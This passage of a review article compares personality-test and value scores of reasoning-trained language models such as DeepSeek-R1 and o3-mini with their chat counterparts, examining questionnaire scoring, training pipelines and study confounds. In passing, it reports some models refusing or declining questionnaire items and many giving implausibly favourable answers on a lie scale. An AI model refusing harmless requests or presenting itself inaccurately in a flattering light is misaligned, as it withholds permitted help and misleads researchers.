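# Personality Test Scores of Reasoning-Trained Language Models and Their Chat Predecessors

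## The questionnaires, the models and how a score is produced

Researchers give large language models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of the tested models are chat models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answer a question directly. Others are reasoning-trained models, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which write a long reasoning text before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reasoning reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in areas such as mathematics and code and is rewarded for correct final answers. It is hard to establish whether this training also changes a model's personality test scores, because two models that differ in reasoning training usually differ in several other ways too.

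### The traits and their questionnaires

The Big Five are openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness, energy), agreeableness (trust, altruism, modesty) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, irritability and low mood). Psychologists treat each trait as a dimension and place everyone somewhere along it. The dark triad is a separate set of three socially aversive traits that all involve callousness and manipulation. Machiavellianism also involves planning and concern for one's reputation, psychopathy involves impulsiveness and thrill-seeking, and narcissism involves grandiosity.

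*Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the psychological tests that researchers have given to language models. The BFI-44, or Big Five Inventory, has 44 short statements, which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The IPIP-NEO covers the same five traits. The original has 300 items, and later researchers cut it to 120 and to 60. The usual questionnaire for the dark triad is the SD3, or Short Dark Triad, which has nine statements for each trait and uses the same five-point scale. Some studies replace the Big Five questionnaires with the HEXACO, which measures honesty-humility and five traits similar to the Big Five.

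Most of these statements are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait. The rest are reverse-keyed. For example, agreeing with "Tends to be quiet" lowers the extraversion score on the BFI-44, and agreeing with "I have never gotten into trouble with the law" lowers the psychopathy score on the SD3. The table gives a sample statement for each trait and the counts from the published keys. The BFI-44 key is in the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* sheet. The last column gives the calculated score of a respondent who rates every statement 4, whatever its content.

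| Trait | Sample statement | Statements | Reverse-keyed | Score if every rating is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | "Is original, comes up with new ideas" | 10 | 2 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | "Perseveres until the task is finished" | 9 | 4 | 3.11 |
| Extraversion | "Is talkative" | 8 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Agreeableness | "Is helpful and unselfish with others" | 9 | 4 | 3.11 |
| Neuroticism | "Worries a lot" | 8 | 3 | 3.25 |
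| Machiavellianism | "Most people can be manipulated" | 9 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Narcissism | "People see me as a natural leader" | 9 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Psychopathy | "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" | 9 | 2 | 3.56 |

### From ratings to a score

The BFI-44 extraversion score is the mean of eight ratings. A model might give these ratings: talkative 4, reserved 4, full of energy 3, generates a lot of enthusiasm 5, tends to be quiet 2, assertive 4, sometimes shy 1, outgoing 4. Three of the statements are reverse-keyed (reserved, quiet, shy), so the scorer replaces each of those ratings with 6 minus the rating. Reserved goes from 4 to 2, quiet from 2 to 4, and shy from 1 to 5. The eight values then add up to 31, and the mean is 31/8, or 3.88. Without the recoding, the same answers would give 27/8, or 3.38, which is half a point lower.

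Dong and colleagues describe the BFI score as an average. Others, such as the University of Salford on its page *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, report the total, which runs from 8 to 40 for extraversion and from 10 to 50 for openness. A reader has to know which method a study uses before comparing its scores with those from other studies.

Reverse-keyed statements partly protect a score against response bias, the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the statement says. If a scale has *n* statements, of which *k* are reverse-keyed, and a respondent shifts every rating up by *d*, the score moves by *d*(*n* − 2*k*)/*n*. A one-point shift moves the agreeableness score by only 0.11, but it moves the Machiavellianism score by the full point because that scale has no reverse-keyed statements. If a reasoning-trained model agrees less readily with statements in general than a chat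 model does, it will therefore look clearly less Machiavellian and hardly less agreeable, even if nothing specific to manipulation has changed.

### Giving the test to a model

A person reads the sheet and writes numbers in the blanks. For a model, the researcher has to turn the sheet into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the simplest prompt is a reformatted version of the human item. In practice, this prompt contains the instructions, a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", the meaning of the five numbers, and usually a request to reply with only a number. Even this step involves small decisions. For example, the SD3 prints its statements under the names of the three traits, and its instructions tell the tester to remove those headings. A researcher who pastes the whole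 questionnaire into a prompt could easily forget to do so.

The researcher then chooses whether to send the statements one at a time or together. A language model computes the probability of each next token from all the text before it, so when forty statements share a conversation, the answer to the fortieth depends partly on the previous thirty-nine ratings. Separate conversations remove that dependence, but no human takes the test in that form. *Beyond BFI* (2025) kept the questionnaire fixed for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and changed only the number of questions per prompt or whether the earlier dialogue was included, and the BFI scores shifted substantially. Two studies may therefore report different scores for the same model only because they presented the statements differently.

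Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token. Ye and colleagues explain that this makes the output deterministic, so a hundred runs of the same prompt produce the same answers to the questionnaire. With sampling, the ratings vary from run to run, and researchers average them.

The researcher must then find the rating in the reply, but some replies contain no usable rating. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), the small model Llama3.1-8B chose "C" on a Myers-Briggs questionnaire (a popular test that sorts people into sixteen types), although the instructions allowed only "A" and "B". A study needs a rule for such cases, and dropping them can bias the score if a model fails mostly on the unpleasant statements. With an open-weight chat model, one whose parameters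 anyone can download, the researcher can instead compare the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 as the next token, without generating a reply. This method works less well for a reasoning-trained model, because the rating comes only after a reasoning text and the probabilities depend on which text the model happened to write. A limit on reply length that suits a chat model can also cut off the reasoning before the rating appears.

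Prompting methods that suit chat models can also work poorly on reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently degrade R1's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. A questionnaire prompt tuned on chat models could therefore put R1 at a disadvantage unrelated to personality.

Reports differ on how much scores vary between runs. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how stable model personality stays across contexts, averaged five independent trials under neutral conditions and found minimal variance. *A Comparative Study*, which treated each model as one individual taking the test repeatedly, reported a variance of 1.38 for GPT-4o on conscientiousness and 1.68 for a DeepSeek model on agreeableness, and interpreted these as signs of instability. Whether they are depends on the scoring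 convention, since a variance of 1.4 would be very large for a mean score between 1 and 5 but small for a total score between 9 and 45.

A respondent in human research is a person, but in model research it can be a run, a variant of the prompt, or a model, and the choice determines what the statistics describe. Suppose a researcher runs a chat model and a reasoning-trained model 100 times each, and the scores of each have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of each mean is 0.2/√100, or 0.02, so a gap of 0.1 between the models is highly significant. This is good evidence that these two models differ under this prompt. But for the question of whether reasoning training changes scores, the sample is a single pair of models, however many times each is run.

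Researchers separately disagree about whether the score measures anything like a trait in a machine. Ye and colleagues use trait terms only to describe systematic patterns in responses and claim nothing about inner states, which is a sensible way to read the scores for now.

### How chat models and reasoning-trained models come about

Both kinds of model begin as a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Chat models then go through supervised fine-tuning, where they learn to imitate example answers. Usually they also go through reinforcement learning on human preferences, where they learn to produce answers that people (or a reward model that imitates their judgements) rate highly. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the chat model it released in December 2024, in this way from a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base.

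R1 starts from the same base. It is a sibling of the V3 chat model, and calling V3 its predecessor is correct only in the sense that V3 came out first. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes two reasoning-trained models. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took V3-Base and applied reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning at all. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program checks each against the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and also rewards the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The algorithm (GRPO, for Group Relative Policy Optimization) then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

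A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

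This reward doesn't depend on how the model describes itself, so any effect on a personality score would be a side effect. Such an effect is possible because the model can change a lot over a long training run. A penalty discourages it from diverging from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight and replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps.

R1 itself went through a longer training process, with four stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand reasoning texts in a conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning to train reasoning, followed by another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. The final reinforcement learning stage combined checkable tasks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this process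 as alternating between supervised and reinforcement learning stages.

Several parts of this training could plausibly change a model's answer to "I see myself as someone who...". The conversational texts use the first person by design, to improve the user experience. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns. About 200,000 of the 800,000 examples are unrelated to reasoning and cover writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of these examples from V3's fine-tuning data. It added the preference rewards in the last 400 steps of the final stage.

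DeepSeek's measurements at each R1 checkpoint give some idea of which training stage changes a model's manner. During the stage of pure reasoning reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares answers to open-ended requests, rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while the score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. In the final stage, which used preference rewards, AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME barely changed. Although these are not personality tests, the results suggest that the parts of R1's training that most affect how it comes across to users are those it shares with ordinary chat models.

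DeepSeek also published smaller "distilled" versions of R1, which it made by supervised fine-tuning of other existing models on R1's outputs, without a reinforcement learning stage. These models learned to imitate reasoning texts, so a study that tests them cannot measure the direct effect of rewarding correct answers.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, using a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes four stages after pre-training for the largest models. The first two resemble R1's, with supervised training on a small set of long reasoning texts followed by reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the third, "thinking mode fusion", the team fine-tuned the resulting model on examples with and without reasoning. The fourth was general reinforcement learning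 on more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards based partly on user preferences.

A user can turn the thinking off with a flag in the message or through a software setting. With the setting, the software inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, and the model has learned to answer directly after it (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). A user can also set a budget, so that the software stops the reasoning at a chosen length and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far.

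Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B went through all four training stages. The team trained the smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the 30B-A3B model by distillation from the large ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time. The student first learns from the teacher's outputs in both modes, then writes its own answers while training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Academic groups often prefer the small models because they are cheap to run, so their studies often test models such as Qwen3-8B that learned to reason from a larger model.

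OpenAI has published little about how it trained its o-series, which includes o1 and o3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists o3 beside R1 as a reasoning model optimised through reinforcement learning, but a researcher who compares GPT-4o with o3 cannot say what else differs between them.

### Three comparison designs

The studies of personality scores use three designs, and the designs differ in what they hold fixed.

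| Design | Example | Held fixed | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release comparison | DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1 | The questionnaire and prompt; the base model, if the developer used one for both | All later training, and the reasoning text before the answer |
| Mode comparison | Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off | The weights, and so all training | The reasoning text, and the signal that switches it |
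| Training experiment | One model before and after researchers train it further | The starting weights, the questionnaire and prompt | The added training |

A little notation shows how the first two fit together. Write S(R, on) for the score of a reasoning-trained model that thinks before answering, S(R, off) for the same model with thinking off, and S(C) for the chat model. Then

S(R, on) − S(C) = [S(R, on) − S(R, off)] + [S(R, off) − S(C)]

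A release comparison measures the left-hand side, while a mode comparison measures the first bracket, the effect of writing the reasoning text. The second bracket is the effect of different weights, which includes everything the developer did differently, not only reasoning reinforcement learning. The two effects can have opposite signs and cancel, so a release comparison may show no difference even when both are real. A mode comparison that shows no difference does not rule out that reasoning training changed the weights and shifted the scores equally in both modes.

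Comparing the two modes has a further weakness for Qwen3. In the fusion stage, the examples with reasoning came from the model's own answers to mathematics, code, logic and science problems, while the examples without reasoning covered a wider range, including creative writing and role-playing. The modes share weights, but the model learned them from different material, so the empty reasoning block may prompt the style of the examples without reasoning as well as stopping the reasoning. A difference in scores between the modes may therefore not come from the reasoning itself.

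Only a training experiment can isolate the effect of reasoning reinforcement learning. It needs a control, which is a second copy of the starting model that gets the same amount of training with a different reward or different data. Without one, a change in scores might come from any further training. R1-Zero comes close to such an experiment because DeepSeek trained it from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning with accuracy and format rewards. But its scores are hard to compare with those of V3-Base, because a base model continues text and does not reliably follow an instruction to rate a statement from 1 to 5.

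Separate chat and reasoning models are also becoming less common, at least among open-weight families. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) ran Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters in both thinking and non-thinking modes, so Qwen's newer generation has kept the merged design. It also lists non-thinking runs of Gemma4-E2B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which suggests that those models can switch modes too. It is harder to tell from outside whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have merged their closed flagship models, because a product with a reasoning-effort setting could use one set of weights or several. Where a family has merged, a release comparison has to use an older chat model, so the newer model also differs in having newer pre-training data.

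## Trait scores of separately released chat and reasoning models

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a good pair to compare because they are the same size and DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. In a set of Big Five scores from 2025, R1 is slightly below V3 on all five traits, including neuroticism. The gap is smaller than the one between two chat versions of GPT-4o, and most of it probably comes from R1 giving lower ratings in general. OpenAI's reasoning models don't shift consistently in any direction. The most consistent shift in the published numbers is in values, where reasoning models put more weight on caring for other people, though this has another possible explanation.

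### A Big Five score without a questionnaire

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models, including both DeepSeek models and several from OpenAI. It introduced a new set of items to avoid statements such as "I am talkative", which models have probably seen in training and which are hard to apply to a language model.

The researchers began with 104 real questions drawn equally from four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, and the Dear Abby advice column. GPT-4o wrote five different answers to each question, which gave 520 query-response pairs. The researchers recruited 681 people online, and about 46 of them rated each pair on a six-point scale for how similar the response was to their own thoughts. Participants also completed the BFI-10, a ten-statement version of the Big Five Inventory, and a 21-item questionnaire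 that measures ten basic values.

A pair became an item for a trait if people's ratings of it correlated with their score on that trait at 0.3 or more, with p < 0.05. For example, one user asked how to deal with boredom that led to impulse spending, and the response suggested urban exploration, photography challenges and geocaching. People who found that response similar to their own thoughts tended to be more extraverted (a correlation of 0.33), so a model that rates it "very much like me" gets a higher extraversion score.

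The models rated the same responses at temperature 0 under six prompts, which combined three wordings with two orders of the answer options. A trait score is the mean rating over the trait's items and the six prompts, on a scale from 1 to 6. Han and colleagues do not report the spread of these scores.

This method ties each item to real differences between people, a link that questionnaires rewritten for models often lack. But the team tested 2,600 correlations (520 pairs times five traits) and kept the 287 that were large enough in either direction. With 46 raters, about 4% of the correlations, or roughly 110, would pass that threshold by chance even if no pair were related to any trait, so over a third of the 287 could be noise.

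Neuroticism seems to be measured with especially few items. All 27 published scores are multiples of 1/36 before rounding, which fits six items rated under six prompts. Chance alone should produce about eleven positive correlations of the required size, more than six, so I would not put much weight on this trait's scores. The scoring rule also keeps only positive correlations, so there are no reverse-keyed items, and a model that gives lower ratings to everything will get lower scores on every trait.

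### DeepSeek and OpenAI pairs on the Big Five

The table gives the published scores for the two DeepSeek models and the OpenAI models most relevant for comparison. The last column is the calculated mean of the five trait scores.

| Model | Kind | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 4.26 | 4.13 | 3.75 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.98 |
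| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 4.17 | 4.05 | 3.67 | 3.71 | 3.53 | 3.83 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 3.11 | 3.12 | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.28 | 3.11 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 4.29 | 3.80 | 3.36 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Chat | 3.71 | 3.45 | 3.32 | 3.40 | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | Chat | 4.07 | 3.99 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 3.78 | 3.89 |

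R1 scores lower than V3 by 0.06 on openness, 0.23 on conscientiousness, 0.12 on extraversion, 0.09 on agreeableness and 0.17 on neuroticism, an average of 0.13. Subtracting each model's own mean from its scores removes any uniform difference between the two. R1 is then higher by 0.07 on openness, 0.01 on extraversion and 0.04 on agreeableness, and lower by 0.10 on conscientiousness and 0.04 on neuroticism. None of these differences is larger than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale.

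The trait differences may be an artefact of a general reluctance to call a response similar to "your own thoughts". The subtraction doesn't prove this, since it would also remove a real fall in all five traits at once. But such a fall would be a strange personality change, because in people neuroticism tends to be lower when conscientiousness and agreeableness are higher, so a less neurotic model should score higher on those two. General reluctance is a simpler explanation, and it could plausibly arise when a model reasons about what the question means when asked of a machine.

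The gap between V3 and R1 is also small compared with the gaps between versions of the same chat model. GPT-4o's November version scored higher than its August version by 0.36 on openness, 0.54 on conscientiousness, 0.43 on extraversion and 0.45 on agreeableness, while its neuroticism score barely changed. Mistral Small's openness score rose from 1.86 to 4.29 between its September 2024 and January 2025 versions. Since chat releases can differ this much without reasoning training, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between V3 and R1 is very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training.

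OpenAI's models are harder to pair because no chat model is known to share a base with o1-mini or o3-mini. GPT-4o mini is the closest counterpart by name, and o1-mini scores lower than it on every trait, by 1.06 on openness and 0.93 on conscientiousness but only 0.25 on neuroticism. Much of this difference is again a lower overall level, since o1-mini's five scores are all close to 3. After subtracting each model's mean score, o1-mini is still lower on openness and conscientiousness but 0.46 higher on neuroticism.

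o3-mini has nearly the same overall level as GPT-4o mini, so lower ratings in general can't explain its differences. It is lower on conscientiousness (by 0.25) and extraversion (0.31), and higher on neuroticism (0.28), openness (0.12) and agreeableness (0.06). Conscientiousness is therefore the one trait that falls in all three pairs both before and after the correction. I wouldn't read much into it, though. Two of the three pairs share GPT-4o mini, which has the highest conscientiousness of the GPT models in the study. Against the August version of GPT-4o, o3-mini would be 0.35 higher on conscientiousness.

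*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* gave each of its models the Chinese version of the BFI-2, a 60-statement successor to the BFI-44, 100 times. It lists "Deepseek-V3/R1" as a single respondent, so its scores cannot be used to compare V3 with R1.

### Values shift more regularly than traits

Han and colleagues were mainly interested in values, and they do report an effect of reasoning on these. They score ten values in the same way as the traits, but also subtract the model's average rating over all items. This removes the general tendency to give high or low ratings, so a positive score means that the model rated that value above its own average.

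They found higher Benevolence in o1-mini (0.72) and o3-mini (0.82) than in the other GPT models on average. Benevolence here means concern for the welfare of people one is often in contact with. The average of the six other GPT models works out at 0.49, but it includes GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.10, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.79 without reasoning training. Comparing with the average therefore makes the difference between reasoning and chat models look clearer than it is.

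Their appendix compares base models and reasoning variants from other developers. The table lists those pairs with the DeepSeek pair and the two OpenAI pairs. Each cell gives the chat score, then the reasoning score. The last column gives the variance of each model's ten value scores, calculated with the method the appendix uses for models of different sizes.

| Pair | Universalism | Benevolence | Self-Direction | Conformity | Stimulation | Variance |
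|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.51, 0.78 | 0.34, 0.70 | 0.06, −0.08 | 0.08, −0.01 | 0.11, 0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini, o1-mini | 0.32, 0.23 | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.05, −0.10 | 0.19, −0.13 | 0.16, 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini, o3-mini | 0.32, 0.72 | 0.46, 0.82 | 0.28, 0.79 | 0.05, −0.16 | 0.19, 0.01 | 0.16, 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 0.40, 0.43 | 0.65, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.64 | 0.13, 0.09 | −0.15, −0.20 | 0.14, 0.17 |
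| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.32, 0.47 | 0.65, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.71 | 0.15, 0.08 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.17, 0.28 |

Benevolence and Self-Direction (independent thought and action) rise in all five pairs, Benevolence by 0.16 to 0.36, while Conformity and Stimulation (excitement and novelty) fall in all five. The Claude row compares two modes of the same model, because Anthropic offers thinking as a setting. It shows a similar pattern to the other rows, which suggests that the reasoning text itself may contribute. Han and colleagues likewise speculate that step-by-step reasoning may progressively reinforce ethical orientations.

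The reasoning models' higher Benevolence scores may partly reflect greater use of the ends of the rating scale. In four of the five pairs, the reasoning model's ratings also differ more between values, as the last column shows. Using the ends of the scale more moves scores further from zero in both directions, and Benevolence was already among the highest scores for each of these chat models. Han and colleagues see the same widening in larger models, where nobody would attribute it to reasoning. However, this can't explain every difference, because o1-mini has higher Benevolence with less spread, and Conformity changes sign in three pairs, which stretching alone would not do.

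Smaller distilled models, which were trained to imitate R1's outputs, don't follow the pattern well. They score higher on Benevolence than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models of the same size at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but lower at 7 billion (0.34 against 0.47). They score lower on Universalism, a concern for all people and for nature, at all three sizes. So supervised training on reasoning texts does not reliably produce the shift, at least in small models.

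Higher Benevolence should be treated as a result about values, not as evidence of higher agreeableness. In the same study, R1's agreeableness is 0.09 lower than V3's, or 0.04 higher after removing the overall level.

### Twenty-two models on Russian questionnaires

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of recent models. The researchers gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, covering 56 traits and symptoms. The questionnaires include the BFI-2, the SD3, the Eysenck Personality Inventory (EPI, answered by agreeing or disagreeing), a hostility inventory and several screening tests for anxiety and depression. The models include R1, o4-mini, several GPT-5 versions and OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

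Fedorinina and colleagues put the whole questionnaire in one prompt. They told the model that it was a human taking a psychological test and should give the first answer that came to mind. They chose this wording because it produced the fewest refusals. Most models completed each questionnaire nine times (three times at each of three temperatures), and five completed it six times.

Because of this prompt, the scores may reflect the kind of human each model imagines rather than how the model describes itself. When the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, many explanations described simulating a hypothetical, balanced person.

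Neuroticism on the EPI was high in almost all the models. Gemma 3, a small chat model from Google, and GigaChat, from the Russian company Sber, had the highest scores. GPT-5.2 and a model that the paper calls both GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna had the lowest. This finding conflicts with the BFI-2 results in *A Comparative Study*, where the DeepSeek respondent scored 18.35 and GPT-4o 18.42 on neuroticism, near the bottom of a scale that runs from 12 to 60. The two studies used different models, languages, questionnaires and prompts, any of which might explain the conflict. Given these mixed results, it is not safe to assume that language models are neurotic when asking whether reasoning training changes neuroticism.

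High distress scores and insecure attachment don't separate the reasoning models from the chat models. Among the reasoning models, the two gpt-oss models appear to have the most troubling scores, with elevated depression, anxiety and neuroticism. On a questionnaire about attachment, the way a person relates to others in close relationships, 17 of the 21 models with a result scored as secure, but gpt-oss-20b scored as fearful-avoidant and gpt-oss-120b as anxious-preoccupied. The chat models Gemma 3 and GigaChat also scored as fearful-avoidant and had the same raised symptom scores.

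The paper reports the highest Machiavellianism and aggression in Qwen3, and pronounced dark traits in GigaChat and DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.2-chat-latest scored particularly high on hostility, resentment and suspicion. These results are only weak evidence that chat models score darker, because the Qwen3 version tested is an instruct model without a thinking mode, and the study does not include the thinking version of the same model. The Machiavellianism scale of the SD3 also has no reverse-keyed statements, so a tendency to agree with statements could by itself produce Qwen3's high score on that scale.

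GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-chat-latest are closer to a matched pair. Their profiles were nearly identical on the 16PF, an older questionnaire that measures sixteen traits, but GPT-5.2 had among the lowest neuroticism scores and the chat version had some of the highest hostility scores. Fedorinina and colleagues left every setting except temperature at its default, so it is unclear how much either model reasoned before answering.

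o4-mini was moderately stable. Its scores varied between runs by 14% of their mean on average, compared with 16% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for GPT-4.1 mini. (R1's figure was 12% and that of the later chat model DeepSeek-V3.1 was 29%.) Stability can have an uninteresting cause, however. In one explanation, o4-mini wrote that it had no real self on which to base its preferences and was not allowed to lie, so it had settled on answering "1" throughout. A score produced that way depends only on the questionnaire's key. The researchers warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model actually arrived at its answers, but a look at the raw ratings would settle whether this happened.

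R1 had the most missing responses (53), followed by gpt-oss-20b (17). The paper attributes R1's gaps to formatting and parsing failures, although elsewhere it says that R1 refused the attachment questionnaire. gpt-oss-20b either refused on safety grounds or asked for more information about the user. The researchers did not fill in the missing answers, so the reasoning models' averages are based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set.

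The EPI also includes a Lie Scale, which counts answers that make the respondent look implausibly good. Eighteen of the 22 models had elevated scores, all except the two gpt-oss models, GPT-5.5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Fedorinina and colleagues interpret the elevated scores as a result of alignment training, which rewards safe and prosocial output. The gpt-oss models also gave some of the least flattering answers elsewhere. But R1 and o4-mini had elevated scores like the chat models, so reasoning training by itself doesn't seem to remove this tendency to give implausibly good answers.

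In a separate part of the study, 15 people took the questionnaires and then gave them to the chatbot they used most. Across 40 scales, the correlation between each person's profile and their chatbot's ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. This is weaker evidence that the chatbots adapted to their users than the correlations suggest, because people and models both tend to score high on certain scales and low on others. A person's profile would therefore also correlate with that of a stranger's chatbot. A better test would be whether each person's profile correlates more strongly with their own chatbot's than with those of other people's chatbots.

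### Playing an assigned personality

*Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics* (Kruijssen and Emmons, 2025) also compares OpenAI's chat and reasoning models, but it measures how closely their test results match a personality they were assigned. GPT-4o generated ten characters, each with a score from 1 to 5 on every Big Five trait and a matching communication style, goals and life story. The researchers put each character into the system prompt of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1, then gave each model a 50-item Big Five test, one statement at a time, and a Myers-Briggs test.

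Overall accuracy, an average of 16 measures where 1 is perfect, was 0.63 for GPT-4o mini, 0.78 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for o3-mini and 0.79 for o1. The 16 measures had a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.22, so there is no meaningful difference between GPT-4o and o1. Kruijssen and Emmons also ran a version in which the agent had to justify each answer. Accuracy rose to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini, fell to 0.72 for GPT-4o and hardly changed for o1, at 0.78. They attribute these results to a combination of intelligence and reasoning ability. I find that hard to accept as it stands, because the instructions told the agent to give its numerical answer before the justification, so the justification could influence only the answers to later statements.

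This kind of accuracy measures how closely an agent matches its assigned traits, not the model's default trait scores. An agent told to have an extraversion of 2 is accurate if it scores 2, whether the model would have scored 1 or 5 without instructions. Two models with the same default could also differ in accuracy because one follows instructions better.

The default can show through only when the acting fails. Suppose that the score is a mixture of the assigned value and the default:

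score = w × assigned + (1 − w) × default

If w is 1, the scores don't depend on the default, so the experiment can't measure it. But on openness, the agents scored between 3 and 5 even when they were assigned much less open characters. If an assigned 2 comes out as 3 and an assigned 5 as 5, then w is 2/3 and the default is 5. This is only a rough illustration, since the real relationship may not be linear and scores cannot go above 5. The tendency towards high openness appeared in all four models, so there is no sign that reasoning training adds or removes it. It also fits the results of Han and colleagues, in which most models, including V3 and R1, scored higher on openness than on the other four traits.

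### What else differs between two releases

Release date confounds these comparisons because a reasoning model almost always comes out later than the chat model it is compared with. Between versions of GPT-4o released months apart, trait scores changed by more than the gap between V3 and R1.

Han and colleagues found that larger models generally distinguish more sharply between values. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, so the difference between GPT-4o mini and o3-mini could also be partly due to size. The DeepSeek pair avoids this problem, and the study ran both DeepSeek models through the same hosting company.

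Chat tuning can shift scores by as much as reasoning supposedly does. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in ChatGPT scored 0.40 on Benevolence, while the three dated versions scored between 0.53 and 0.79. Han and colleagues think optimisation for chat is the likely reason. R1's chat tuning also differs from V3's.

When a study uses a consumer product, the product's hidden system prompt may affect the scores. Fedorinina and colleagues tested seven models through both their chat interfaces and the API, and hostility scores were lower through the API. The chat accounts also had memory features and belonged to regular users, so the system prompt is only one possible cause of the difference.

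These confounds make it impossible to attribute any difference between the OpenAI models to reasoning reinforcement learning. V3 and R1 have the same size and base model, so these cannot explain a difference in their scores, but the rest of R1's training or the reasoning text it writes before each rating could.

The last table gives the direction of each shift. "Corrected" means after subtracting each model's mean over the five traits. The final column shows whether the matched pairs agree. All the pairs come from Han and colleagues, so agreement between studies remains untested.

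| Measure | Reasoning model compared with chat model | Pairs | Do the pairs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Lower in two, higher in one | 3 | No |
| Conscientiousness | Lower in all | 3 | Yes, but o3-mini is higher than the August GPT-4o |
| Extraversion | Lower in all | 3 | Yes, but only o3-mini's gap remains when corrected |
| Agreeableness | Lower in two, higher in one | 3 | No; all slightly higher when corrected |
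| Neuroticism | Lower in two, higher in one | 3 | No, and the score rests on about six items |
| Dark triad | No matched comparison | 0 | Fedorinina and colleagues name high and low scorers without pairing them |
| Benevolence (a value) | Higher in all | 4, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two modes | Yes, but distilled models are mixed |

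## The same model with thinking on and off

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off avoids many of the problems of comparing two releases, because a single set of weights produces both sets of answers. The largest experiment of this kind found that a model's ratings of the same statement vary more between runs when it thinks first. The effect on average trait scores is less clear, because the researchers plotted the averages but did not report a statistical test.

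### The PERSIST experiment

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) built PERSIST, a testing framework that measures how much personality scores change when only the presentation of the questionnaire changes. The version they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 has a larger reasoning experiment, which adds Claude and OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

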